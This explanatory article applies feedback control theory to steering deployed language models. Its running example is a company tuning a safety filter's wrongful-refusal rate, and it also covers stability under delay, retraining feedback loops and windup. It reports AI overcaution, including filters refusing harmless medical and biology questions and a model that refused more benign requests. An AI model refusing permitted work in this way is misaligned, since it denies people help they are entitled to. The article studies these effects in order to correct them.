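# Feedback control theory and the steering of deployed AI models by their own metrics

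## What does it mean to steer a deployed model by feedback?

Feedback control means measuring what a system does, comparing the measurement with a desired value, and changing something in the system when the two differ. Control theory is the mathematics of feedback control. Engineers use it to work out when a correction will settle, when it will oscillate, and which disturbances it cannot remove. They apply it to boilers, aircraft, chemical plants and cruise control in cars. In recent years researchers have begun to apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. The companies that run these models already practise a loose form of feedback control. They watch how a released model behaves, and when a measurement drifts from the value they want, they change a prompt, a filter or the model itself.

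One number a company can steer by is the wrongful-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. AI companies usually report it as over-refusal. For example, a safety filter might block a nurse's question about which dose of a painkiller is dangerous, or a student's question about how a virus enters a cell. If a company finds the rate at 12 percent and wants it at 4 percent, it can loosen the filter, but it has to decide how far to loosen it in one step and how soon to measure the rate again.

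### The parts of a loop

FBSwiki, the online companion to a standard textbook by the control engineers Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray, defines feedback in its *Introduction* as a connection between two or more systems in which each influences the other. A feedback loop that engineers build repeatedly measures a system (sensing), works out a correction (computation) and applies it (actuation). A heated room and a deployed language model both have these parts.

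| Part | Room with a thermostat | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| System (engineers say "plant") | the room and its heater | the model with its prompts, tools and users |
| Metric | the temperature | the share of harmless requests that it refuses |
| Target ("setpoint") | 20 °C | 4 percent |
| Error | temperature minus 20 | refusal rate minus 4 |
| Lever ("actuator") | the heater's power | a filter's threshold, a prompt, the weights |
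| Controller | the thermostat | the program or team that turns the error into a change of the lever |
| Disturbance | an open window | a shift in what users ask |

Users are part of the system being controlled. When a filter loosens, people who had given up on asking medical questions may start asking them again, so the metric changes both because the filter is looser and because the requests are different. Measurement also takes time, since someone has to read a sample of refused requests and judge which were harmless. One cycle of measuring and correcting is called a period. If a correction relies on a measurement that is two periods old, the loop has a delay of two.

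Anthropic's handling of its model Claude Fable 5 has all these parts, though people rather than a formula close the loop. Automatic filters called classifiers check requests on sensitive topics such as biology, and when one fires, a less capable model answers instead. In Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, from the launch in June 2026, the company called the filters deliberately conservative, warned that harmless technical work would sometimes trigger them, and promised to reduce false positives after launch. In August it loosened the biology filter. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, put the fall in biology blocks at about 85 percent, but that figure counts blocks of every kind, so it doesn't give the rate of wrongful refusals. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic described the tuning as slow, iterative work to avoid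 both false alarms and missed harmful requests. Customers provide part of the sensing, and a support page from Anthropic says their feedback helps guide the same kind of work on the later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

### Open loops, closed loops and maximizers

A loop is closed when the measurement changes the correction, and open otherwise. An open-loop company would study its model before release, estimate that the filter will wrongly refuse 12 percent of harmless requests, choose a setting that lowers the rate by 8 points, and ship. If the estimate is right, the rate is 4 percent. Then a hospital chain signs up and sends many medical questions, and the uncorrected rate rises to 15 percent. The actual rate is now 7 percent, and it stays there because the setting does not respond to it. A closed loop would remove the extra 3 points without anyone having to know about the hospitals. But feedback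 can make a stable system unstable, and it carries measurement errors into the system's behavior. FBSwiki lists both as drawbacks of feedback.

Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, measured how much feedback can improve a model's ability to meet a target. The task was to write English reading passages at one of five difficulty levels, each defined as a band of US school grades. Ordinary code computed a passage's grade as the mean of four readability formulas. With one prompt and no feedback on difficulty, three commercial models produced a passage in the target band in 21.1 to 31.6 percent of 114 jobs. In the closed-loop version, code measured the passage and prompted the model for a small edit to words or sentences. The code kept the edit only if enough of the source's names, numbers and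 keywords survived and the grade had reached the band or moved closer to its center. After at most five rounds, and fewer than two on average, 92.5 to 98.8 percent of 240 runs ended in the band.

The comparison is imperfect because the models wrote from scratch with the single prompt but started from an existing passage in the loop. Only two of the models were in both halves of the comparison, though those two show the same jump. Success also means only that the formulas gave the right number. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether readers found the passages easier or harder.

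The baseline already included a sensible open-loop correction. In pilot runs, models had written too little, especially at the easy levels, so the prompt for the easiest level asked for 1.4 times the wanted length, or 420 words to get 300. Engineers call this feedforward. It works as long as the model keeps falling short by the same proportion.

Holding a target is also different from maximizing a score. A controller that holds wrongful refusals at 4 percent loosens the filter when the rate is 12 percent, tightens it when the rate is 1 percent, and leaves it alone at 4 percent. An optimizer that minimizes wrongful refusals would keep loosening the filter until it blocked nothing, because that would bring the rate to zero. The company accepts 4 percent because the same filter stops harmful requests, and stopping them means wrongly refusing some others.

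Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is often described as a control loop, as in *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that joins control theory and language models. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the first model toward answers with a high predicted score. Human judgment feeds back into the model, so training does form a loop. But the score has no target value at which the error is zero and the pushing stops. Once the company deploys the model, the loop is open until the next round of training.

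### Three speeds

The fastest loop runs once per token, the word or fragment of a word that a language model produces at each step. It acts on the model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes to produce that token. In activation steering, researchers add a chosen vector, scaled by a strength λ, to these numbers at run time to push the text toward some quality, such as a cheerful tone. Nosrati and colleagues class this as state feedback, which seems generous. If the vector and λ stay the same whatever the model is writing, no measurement changes the correction, so the loop is open. They also describe LiSeCo (linear semantic control), which closes the loop. A probe, trained beforehand, estimates from the activations how strongly the text shows some attribute. The method changes the activations only when this estimate leaves an allowed range, and then by the smallest amount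 that brings it back.

A slower loop runs over a conversation or a day's traffic and adjusts filter thresholds and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. Nosrati and colleagues classify prompting as open-loop control, which is accurate if nobody revisits the prompt. The loop closes when someone rewrites the prompt in response to how the model behaved under the last version.

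The slowest loop runs from release to release and adjusts the model's weights. Two of these loops can act on the same behavior at once. In its June 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the models had become worse in some respects at responding to users who talk about suicide and self-harm. Changes to the chat product's system prompt largely fixed the problem, while the company was also working on it in the training of later models.

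A new release is a disturbance to the faster loops. On cyber-related coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. A threshold that kept the refusal rate at 4 percent with the old weights may not keep it there with the new ones. Factories layer their control loops in the same way. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) describes plants with thousands of simple controllers, which take their targets from slower and more elaborate controllers above them.

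### The refusal rate in numbers

Let y_k be the wrongful-refusal rate in period k, in percent. Let D_k be the rate that the company would see if it corrected nothing, and u_k the position of the lever, in percentage points of refusals that it takes off. Then

y_k = D_k − u_k.

The target is 4, and after each measurement the company moves the lever by a fixed fraction of the error:

u_{k+1} = u_k + L(y_{k−m} − 4).

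L is the loop gain, the fraction of a measured error that one correction removes, and m is the delay in periods. The first equation is a heavy simplification, because operators of real filters can't directly change the rate of wrongful refusals by a chosen number of percentage points, and the effect of a new threshold may take a while to show. But the model is simple enough to work through by hand, and it has many of the same problems as real loops.

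Suppose a period is a day, D stays at 12, the lever starts at 0, L is 0.5 and there is no delay. On day 0 the rate is 12 and the error is 8, so the company raises the lever by half the error, to 4. On day 1 the rate is 12 − 4 = 8 and the error is 4, so the lever rises by 2 to 6. On day 2 the rate is 6 and the error is 2, so the lever rises by 1 to 7. On day 3 the rate is 5 percent, one point above the target.

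If the hospitals arrive on day 3, D rises from 12 to 15. The rate is then 15 − 7 = 8, so the error is 4, and it starts halving again from there. The rule doesn't use D, so the company needs only the measured rate and the lever's current position to apply it.

### Proportional, integral and derivative correction

Most industrial controllers use a scheme called PID, which combines three simple responses to an error. Åström and Murray quote a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97 percent of the regulatory controllers used PID. Here the error is e_k = y_k − 4.

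Proportional correction sets the lever according to the present error:

u_{k+1} = K_P × e_k.

Most people would try proportional control first, but it leaves a lasting error. With K_P = 0.5 and D = 12, the refusal rate runs 12, 8, 10, 9 and settles near 9.3 percent, about 5.3 points above the target. The lever is off zero only while there is an error, so some error has to remain. In the settled state e = 8 − 0.5e, which gives e ≈ 5.3. A higher gain leaves a smaller error but can make the system unstable. In a textbook example from Åström and Murray, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave 50, 33 and 17 percent of the original error, but the response oscillates more as the gain rises, and the system becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

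Integral correction adds up all the errors so far:

u_{k+1} = K_I × (e_0 + e_1 + … + e_k).

The company's rule is an example of integral action, since moving the lever by L times each new error is the same as setting it to L times the sum of the errors so far. On day 3 the lever stood at 0.5 × (8 + 4 + 2) = 7. Åström and Murray prove in a few lines that if a loop with integral action settles, its error is zero. Suppose the lever and the error both come to rest, with the error at some value other than zero. Then the sum changes by that value every period, so the lever keeps moving, which is a contradiction. The proof does not require the system to be linear or to stay the same over time, but it does require the loop to settle, which depends on L and m.

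Derivative correction responds to the change in the error:

u_{k+1} = K_D × (e_k − e_{k−1}).

From day 0 to day 1 the error fell from 8 to 4, a change of −4. With K_D = 0.25, the derivative term would set the lever one point lower than the other terms alone would, because the error is already falling. Together, the derivative and proportional terms act on a straight-line forecast of the error. But the derivative term is sensitive to noise. Two daily refusal rates from small samples will differ by chance, and the term responds to the difference as if it were a trend. Engineers often leave it out. In a survey of boiler and turbine units in Guangdong that Åström and Murray cite, 94.4 percent of the controllers were proportional-integral and only 3.7 percent had all three terms.

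### Who has proposed to treat alignment this way

Several researchers have argued that alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, should look more like controlling a machine in operation and less like getting a design right beforehand. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, compared it with driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Even if a driver could compute every turn of the wheel in advance, small errors would compound, so the driver needs to watch the road. Shah concluded that any alignment proposal should have some way to take in new information about what people want as circumstances change, whether or not it includes an explicit controller. Shah also noted that the comparison is imperfect because the driver knows where Los Angeles is, whereas people do not fully know what they want from AI and so cannot always tell the system how far it is from the goal.

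Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that feedback could also help steer models that keep learning after release or take part in improving themselves, a much more demanding task than holding a refusal rate at 4 percent. According to Millidge, much of the older pessimism about such systems assumes that developers must load exactly the right values at the start and can't correct them later, like a space agency that launches a rocket to Mars and never adjusts its course. Feedback makes precision at the start less important, tolerates a poor model of the system, and often works with a controller far simpler than the system it controls. Millidge attached conditions: the system must start out reasonably well aligned, tests must catch most of the ways it can drift, each adjustment must at least push the system in the intended direction, and the feedback delay must be short, even if developers have to pause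 the system between rounds. Engineers have checked conditions like these for rockets and thermostats, but the argument remains an analogy for self-improving AI because, as Millidge grants, little is known about how self-improvement would unfold.

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, wants the mathematics itself. Alignment research, in Perrier's view, consists too much of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalize or compare, and formal optimal control should be central to it. Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from physical hardware up to society, and proposes that researchers specify for each one what they measure and what they can change. A toy model connects two of the layers. Training moves the weights w by a correction u plus random noise, and a safety metric such as a toxicity score is a known weighted sum of the weights plus more noise:

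w_{t+1} = w_t − u_t + noise, y_t = c·w_t + noise.

A classical theorem shows that, for a system of this form, one can design the best estimator of the hidden weights and the best correction separately, and the two together are still optimal. Language models don't meet the theorem's assumptions, because a model's toxicity is not a linear function of its weights and nobody knows c. The toy model also contains a slip. Perrier's correction to the weights has no term for the target, so it pulls the weights toward zero, and only a second correction, applied to the output, uses the error. Perrier anticipates the objection that language models are too large and too nonlinear for this treatment, and replies that stochastic and robust control exist for uncertain systems and that even approximate models can give useful bounds. The paper contains no experiment that would show how useful those bounds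 are.

Nosrati and colleagues, who surveyed existing methods, are more reserved. They see prompting, activation steering and direct weight editing as control methods that mostly rest on heuristics. Even controllers that use feedback from a model's activations rely on linear approximations that hold only locally, and it is unresolved whether they keep a model safe over long outputs.

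## When does the loop settle, and when does it oscillate?

A loop like the one for the refusal rate is stable if the error dies away to zero after a disturbance that jumps to a new level and stays there. It is unstable if the error keeps growing. A stable loop can still oscillate, overshooting the target several times before it settles. In a linear loop, stability doesn't depend on the size of the disturbance. A loop that corrects for a jump of one point would also correct for a jump of ten, as long as the lever doesn't reach its limit.

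The condition for stability follows from the two equations for the refusal rate. If D stays constant, the error changes only when the lever moves, and raising the lever by L·e_{k−m} lowers the error by the same amount:

e_{k+1} = e_k − L·e_{k−m}.

Neither D nor the target appears here, so whether the loop settles depends only on the gain L and the delay m.

With no delay, the equation becomes e_{k+1} = (1 − L)·e_k, so each correction multiplies the error by 1 − L. The error shrinks toward zero if that factor is between −1 and 1, so L must be between 0 and 2. A gain of 1 removes the error in one step, and above 1 the company overcorrects. With L = 1.5, the rate runs 12, 0, 6, 3, 4.5 percent, alternating above and below the target of 4 as it gets closer. At L = 2, the error changes sign each day but stays the same size, and above 2 each overshoot is larger than the last.

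### What delay does

Suppose the company removes all of the error it last measured (L = 1), but the measurement is one day old. The rate has settled at its target of 4 percent when a shift in what users ask raises it by two points. The daily rate then runs 6, 6, 4, 2, 2, 4 and repeats that cycle forever. On the third day the rate is on target, but the company is still acting on the previous day's 6 percent and takes off another two points. A company that tuned the tone of each chatbot release on complaints about the release before last could produce the same swing, with a cycle of six releases.

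For a delay of m periods, the loop is stable if L is above 0 and below

2·sin(π / (2(2m + 1))).

Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, states this condition in an equivalent form with a cosine, and Değer and Bolat (2017) trace it to a 1976 paper by Levin and May. For this equation, it is a theorem that every error dies out if and only if the gain is below the limit.

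The formula comes from finding the steady wave that the error follows at the limit. A wave falls fastest a quarter of a cycle after its peak. In the loop, the fall from one period to the next is proportional to the error m + ½ periods before the middle of that step. The wave therefore sustains itself if m + ½ periods are a quarter of its cycle, so a full cycle lasts 2(2m + 1) periods. A wave of height A with a cycle of N periods changes by at most 2A·sin(π/N) in one period. Setting this equal to the largest correction, L·A, gives the limit.

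| Delay in periods | Highest gain without overshoot | Gain at which the loop stops settling | Cycle at that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 periods |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 periods |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 10 periods |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 14 periods |
| 14 | 0.025 | 0.11 | 58 periods |

The overshoot column instead shows when the error can shrink by the same factor z every period without changing sign. Substituting such an error into the equation gives L = z^m·(1 − z), which has a maximum of m^m/(m + 1)^(m+1).

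The last row could represent a company that corrects its filter every day but needs two weeks to judge a sample of refusals. For the loop to settle, each correction can remove at most about a tenth of the error it responds to. Close to that limit, the refusal rate would swing over a cycle of nearly two months, which staff could easily mistake for a seasonal change in what users ask.

The next table shows two runs with a delay of two days. In both, the rate has settled at 4 percent when D jumps by two points on day 0.

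| Day | Rate with L = 0.3 (%) | Rate with L = 0.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| 14 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| 18 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The rate doesn't change until day 3 because the first corrections rely on measurements from before the jump. With L = 0.3 the rate then dips about half a point below the target and settles. With L = 0.7 the response looks better at first because the rate falls below the target by day 4, but each swing is wider than the one before. On day 25 the equation would put the rate below zero. A real refusal rate can't be negative, so the swings would stop growing when the filter reached its limit.

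Besides lowering the gain, the company can correct less often. If it moves the lever only every third day, the newest measurement already reflects the previous correction, and the loop behaves as if it had no delay. A gain of 1 then removes the jump completely within three to five days. But any chance error in that one measurement also passes in full into the lever setting.

Delay is more serious when an error grows by itself. Suppose an uncorrected error grows by a factor a each period, perhaps because users copy a trick from one another. Değer and Bolat cite a 1994 result by Kuruklis for this case. A correction proportional to the error m periods ago can stabilize it only if a is below (m + 1)/m, whatever the gain. The uncorrected growth per period must therefore be less than 100 percent with a delay of one period, less than 50 percent with a delay of two, and less than about 7 percent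 with a delay of fourteen.

### Margins, and what a new model does to them

Engineers don't run a loop close to its limit, because they never know the limit exactly. They treat stability as a matter of degree, as FBSwiki's *Frequency Domain Analysis* does, and measure it with margins such as the gain margin, which is the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop stopped settling. For L = 0.3 and a two-day delay, the gain margin is 0.618/0.3, or about 2.1.

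The phase margin is how much later the loop's corrections could come before the loop failed to settle. It is measured at the cycle length where the corrections are exactly as large as the swings in the refusal rate that they respond to, here about 21 days. If corrections of that size came late enough to push the swing along instead of opposing it, the swing would never die out. The margin is expressed in degrees, with 360 degrees to a cycle. For L = 0.3 it is 47 degrees, which is 2.7 days in a 21-day cycle. The delay could therefore rise from two days to four and the loop would still settle, but at five days it would not.

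Lund University's engineering faculty (LTH, 2018) teaches a rule of thumb that the gain margin should be above 2 and the phase margin above 45 degrees. With a two-day delay, a gain of 0.3 just meets both thresholds. A gain of 0.5, which halved the error every day when there was no delay, misses both, with a gain margin of 1.24 and a phase margin of 18 degrees.

These margins matter when the company releases a new model. The refusal equation assumed that moving the lever by one point takes one point off the rate. More generally, let it take off g points:

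y_k = D_k − g·u_k.

The error then follows e_{k+1} = e_k − g·L·e_{k−m}, so the product g·L has to stay below the limit. If a new model changes only D, the loop removes the change like any other disturbance. But a new model can also change g. For example, if more requests now score close to the filter's threshold, moving the threshold by the same amount affects more of them. A controller that worked for months on the old model can therefore oscillate on the new one, even though its settings are the same. If g doubles, a gain of 0.3 acts like 0.6 and the loop barely settles, while a gain of 0.5 acts like 1 and the swings grow.

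Gains also add when several teams correct the same metric. If two teams watch the same refusal rate, and each corrects it through its own lever with a gain of 0.4 and a delay of two days, the combined gain is 0.8. That makes the loop unstable, although it would be stable if only one team were correcting.

### Retraining on data that the model has shaped

Retraining is a feedback loop too. A company that runs a filter collects new requests, labels them, retrains the filter and deploys it. By then, some users have responded to the old filter by rephrasing their questions, leaving, or learning what gets through. So the company trains each version on data that the previous version helped to produce.

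Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem its standard mathematical form. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, for example, and the higher rate makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use gives the same model back. Their main theorem says that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

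ε·β/γ < 1.

The sensitivity ε is how far the data can move, measured by the earth mover's distance, when the model's parameters move by one unit. The earth mover's distance is roughly the average distance one would have to shift the data points to turn one set of data into another. The smoothness β is how much the slope of the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes, can change when a data point moves by one unit. The strong convexity γ is how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. A small change in slope moves the lowest point much farther if the loss is shaped like a shallow bowl than if it is shaped like a steep one.

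The proof follows a change once around the loop. If the deployed model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, so the slope of the loss changes by at most ε·β. The next model, which is at the lowest point of the loss, therefore moves by at most ε·β/γ. If this factor is below 1, each round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable one. The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, uses the same kind of argument. In the refusal loop without delay, the factor is |1 − L|, which is below 1 when L is between 0 and 2.

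Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyzes a case simple enough to set beside the refusal loop. A platform predicts how long people will watch a video. Part of the watch time, s, reflects the quality of the video. The rest is b times the prediction f, because the platform displays videos more prominently if it expects people to watch them. Retraining sets the next prediction to the average watch time observed under the last one:

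f_{t+1} = s + b·f_t.

Each round multiplies the distance from the stable prediction by b, so the loop gain is L = 1 − b, and the limits of 0 and 2 on L become limits of −1 and 1 on b. In the examples here, s is 10 minutes and the starting prediction is zero. With b = 0.5, the next predictions are 10, 15 and 17.5, and they approach 20. A negative b describes a forecast that defeats itself, as when drivers crowd onto a road because an app predicted little traffic there. With b = −0.5, the predictions are 10, 5 and 7.5, and they approach 6.7 from alternating sides. The swings grow if b is below −1, while a b above 1 makes the predictions keep moving away in one direction. With b = 1.5, for example, they are 10, 25 and 47.5.

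A platform can offset a large b by penalizing large predictions during training, which is called regularization. With a penalty of strength δ, the update becomes f_{t+1} = (s + b·f_t)/(1 + δ), which converges if the size of b is below 1 + δ. For b = 1.5 and δ = 2, the predictions settle at 6.7 minutes. But people watch for 10 + 1.5 × 6.7 = 20 minutes, three times as long as predicted, and further retraining will not close the gap. Proportional control left a lasting error in the refusal rate in much the same way. The error may not matter for ranking videos if b is the same for every video, because all the predictions are then wrong by the same factor and the order is right, but the order can be wrong if b differs between videos.

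Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text written by earlier versions. If a fixed share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text, the model's distance from the distribution of human text is multiplied by λ each round. With 90 percent generated text, a tenfold reduction takes about 22 rounds. Progress is far slower if each round's data is added to the old data instead of replacing it. When a tenth of each addition is fresh human text, halving the remaining distance takes about a thousand times as many rounds as the model has already been through. These figures assume unlimited data and perfect training. Under those assumptions, a model that trains only on its own text doesn't change, but other studies Hardt cites found that such models can lose the rarer parts of the original distribution.

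### When retraining cycles

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of their assumptions is violated. In one example, the loss is linear instead of bowl-shaped, so the best model always lies at one end of the allowed range. With each retraining, the model jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data respond to it. In another, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Every prediction is therefore wrong, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. An arbitrarily small change in the prediction around one half can flip the outcome, so no finite ε can bound how strongly the data respond to the model.

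Such jumps are common in practice. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) point to Wisconsin public schools, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. A filter that blocks every request above a threshold makes the same kind of decision. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, lists oscillation under continued retraining among the risks of performative prediction.

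Later work has sharpened the limit at ε·β/γ = 1. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that for some problems, retraining converges no faster than the 2020 theorem guarantees. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that just past the limit, finding a stable model to high precision becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which nobody knows an efficient method. The difficulty above 1 is therefore not only that retraining is a crude method.

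The hard cases include ones in which the data respond linearly to the model. This is consistent with Hardt's results because Anagnostides and colleagues confine every parameter to a fixed range. Without such ranges, solving a set of linear equations gives the stable model in a linear problem. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn against simply adding regularization until the factor drops below 1, because this can eliminate the meaningful solutions.

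### Smaller steps, older data and fewer releases

At each update, a company can move the model only a fraction η of the way to where full retraining on the new data would put it. In the watch-time example, this makes the loop gain η·(1 − b). With b = −3, full retraining diverges, but η = 1/4 gives a gain of 1 and reaches the stable prediction in one update. Small steps cannot help when b is above 1, because the gain is negative for any step size and each update moves the prediction further from the stable one. Hardt's proof for small, noisy training steps has the same asymmetry, allowing negative b of any size but requiring b to stay below 1 + δ. Perdomo and colleagues also proved convergence for gradient steps, but their condition still limits ε, which measures how strongly the data respond but not in which direction.

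Training on older data has a similar damping effect. Khorsandi and colleagues trained on the average of the last two rounds of data. This raised the limit from 1 to about 1.155 in a framework related to the 2020 one, with its own version of the factor. In the watch-time example, averaging two rounds moves the lower limit on b from −1 to −2 but leaves the upper limit at 1.

Farina and Perdomo trained on the whole history. In the example that alternates between 0 and 1, the prediction then settles near one half, because the hundredth round moves it by only a hundredth of the error. They also proved a more general result. Suppose a company uses a learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, and makes each prediction with a version picked at random from all those it has trained. Then no single model would have done noticeably better on average on the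 resulting data, however people respond.

That many versions would be hard to deploy. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year, according to Farina and Perdomo (2026) in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*. Their newer method needs a number of releases roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of digits of precision. If ε·β/γ is at most 1, the company can replace the random mixture with one model whose parameters are the mixture's average. This could be practical for a filter with three adjustable thresholds, but the guarantee is useless for a language model with billions of weights. Their lower bound shows that at high precision no method can do much better in the worst case.

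Releasing less often is different from taking smaller steps. A long wait followed by full retraining does not lower the loop gain, so with b = −1.5 the swings would still grow. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares "greedy" deployment, which releases the model after every small update, with "lazy" deployment, which gathers more data and trains longer between releases. Lazy deployment needs fewer releases but more data. It converges faster when the model strongly affects the data, while greedy deployment works better when the effect is weak. Both have convergence guarantees only when ε·β/γ is below 1.

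People may also take time to adapt. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes cases where new data depend on both the previous data and the deployed model. If habits in the watch-time example move only halfway each round, the loop gain halves and b = −1.5 becomes stable, because the platform retrains on data that still partly reflect old habits. If it waited for people to adapt fully before each retraining, the swings would return.

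Any method that averages over a long history adapts slowly when the world changes for reasons unrelated to the model. After a hundred rounds, a new round counts for only 1 percent of the average. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study data that shift because of both the model and outside drift, and replace the fixed stable model with one that changes along with the environment. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved that when several learners, such as companies, predict the same outcome and update too aggressively, their predictions can become unstable and even mathematically chaotic.

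Almost all of this evidence is mathematics and simulation. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but had to assume a rule for how applicants would change their behavior to get a loan. A stable model also isn't necessarily the best one. In one of their examples, retraining settles on a coefficient of 0.25, although 0.33 would give a lower loss because bolder predictions would make the outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because a company sees no reason in its data to change the model even if a better one exists.

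## What happens when the correction reaches its limit?

The stability results so far assume that the lever can move as far as the rule requires, but real levers have limits. When the required correction exceeds the limit, the lever stays there and further errors no longer move it. Engineers call this saturation. The loop is then open, even though the controller is still running, because the measurement no longer affects the system.

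If a filter scores requests from 0 to 1, its threshold can't leave that range. At 1 the filter blocks nothing, and if the model itself still refuses 6 percent of harmless requests, no threshold will bring the refusal rate down to 4 percent. Activation steering is limited by damage to the model, whose text breaks down if the added vector is too strong. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured such damage in a robot-control model built on a language model. A fixed steering strength of 20, meant to make the robot's arm move faster, cut the average success rate on simulated tasks from 71 percent to 1.8 percent. They therefore kept their feedback controller's strength between 0 and 20, a range that still includes the damaging setting.

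A system prompt has a less definite limit than a threshold, whose range the company knows in advance. A model may follow an instruction only in part, and stronger wording may have no further effect. The company discovers the limit only when changing the prompt no longer changes the metric.

### A disturbance that the lever can't cancel

Suppose L is 0.5, there is no delay, and the lever can lower the refusal rate by 0 to 3 points. D starts at 6, so the lever sits at 2 and the refusal rate is on target at 4 percent. On day 0, D jumps to 9, and after 20 days it returns to 6. Holding the target during those 20 days would take 5 points of correction, 2 more than the lever can provide.

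A program keeps a running total of the correction, adding half of each day's error, and sets the lever to that total, or to the nearest limit if the total is out of range. On day 0 the rate is 7 and the error is 3, so the total rises from 2 to 3.5. The lever goes to its upper limit of 3 and stays there. From then on the rate is 6 and the error is 2, so the total rises by 1 each day. By day 20 the total is 22.5, but the part above 3 has had no effect on the model.

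Then D falls back to 6. With the lever still at 3, the rate is 3 percent, one point below the target, so the total shrinks by half a point a day. The total takes 39 days to fall to 3, and the lever doesn't move until then. Engineers call this build-up of the total "windup". The last two columns of the table show the same loop when the program caps the total at 3.

| Day | D | Running total | Rate (%) | Total stopped at 3 | Rate (%) |
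|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 9 | 3.5 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 | 12.5 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 | 6 | 22.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 21 | 6 | 22 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 22 | 6 | 21.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 40 | 6 | 12.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 59 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 60 | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 4 |

During the long overcorrection, the filter is looser than the company intended, so for more than five weeks it lets through more harmful requests than the company had decided to accept. A chart of wrongful refusals would show this period as an improvement.

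From day 1 to day 19 the lever doesn't move and the error stays at 2. The proof that integral action leaves no error once a loop settles doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the lever follows the sum of the errors, and the lever stops doing so when it reaches its limit.

A lower gain hardly shortens the overcorrection. The total grows by 2L a day during the disturbance and shrinks by L a day afterwards, so the overcorrection lasts about twice as long as the disturbance whatever L is. With L = 0.25, it still lasts about 37 days. If D had returned only to 6.5, the error would be −0.5 instead of −1, and the total would take 78 days to come down.

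Stopping the total at 3 shortens the recovery to a few days, but the rate is still 6 percent for the 20 days before it. To correct more, the company would need a second method, such as retraining the model to refuse less.

Something analogous to windup can happen when people make corrections by hand. Suppose a team adds a sterner instruction every week to a prompt that the model only partly follows. If the next model follows prompts more closely, all of those instructions could take effect at once. As in windup, corrections pile up while they have little effect, and nobody removes them when that changes.

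### Remedies and what they cost

Conditional integration stops adding to the total while the lever is at its limit. *Anti-Windup in PID Control* (Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that stops whenever the controller's output is beyond the limit. This version suits the proportional-integral controllers in that paper, because the proportional term shrinks along with the error and brings the output back into range. The refusal loop has no proportional term, so its total would freeze at 3.5 after day 0, leaving the lever stuck at 3 long after the disturbance had ended. The company should therefore block only the additions that push the total further past the limit.

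Back-calculation, which *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) traces to work by Fertik and Ross in 1967, lets the total pass the limit but removes a fraction b of the excess each period:

I_{k+1} = I_k + L·e_k − b·(I_k − u_k).

Here, I is the running total and u is the lever's actual position. The last term is zero whenever the lever is within its range. With b = 0.5, the total levels off at 5 during the disturbance and is back in range two days after the disturbance ends. With b = 0.1, the total reaches 11.7 and takes ten days to return to range.

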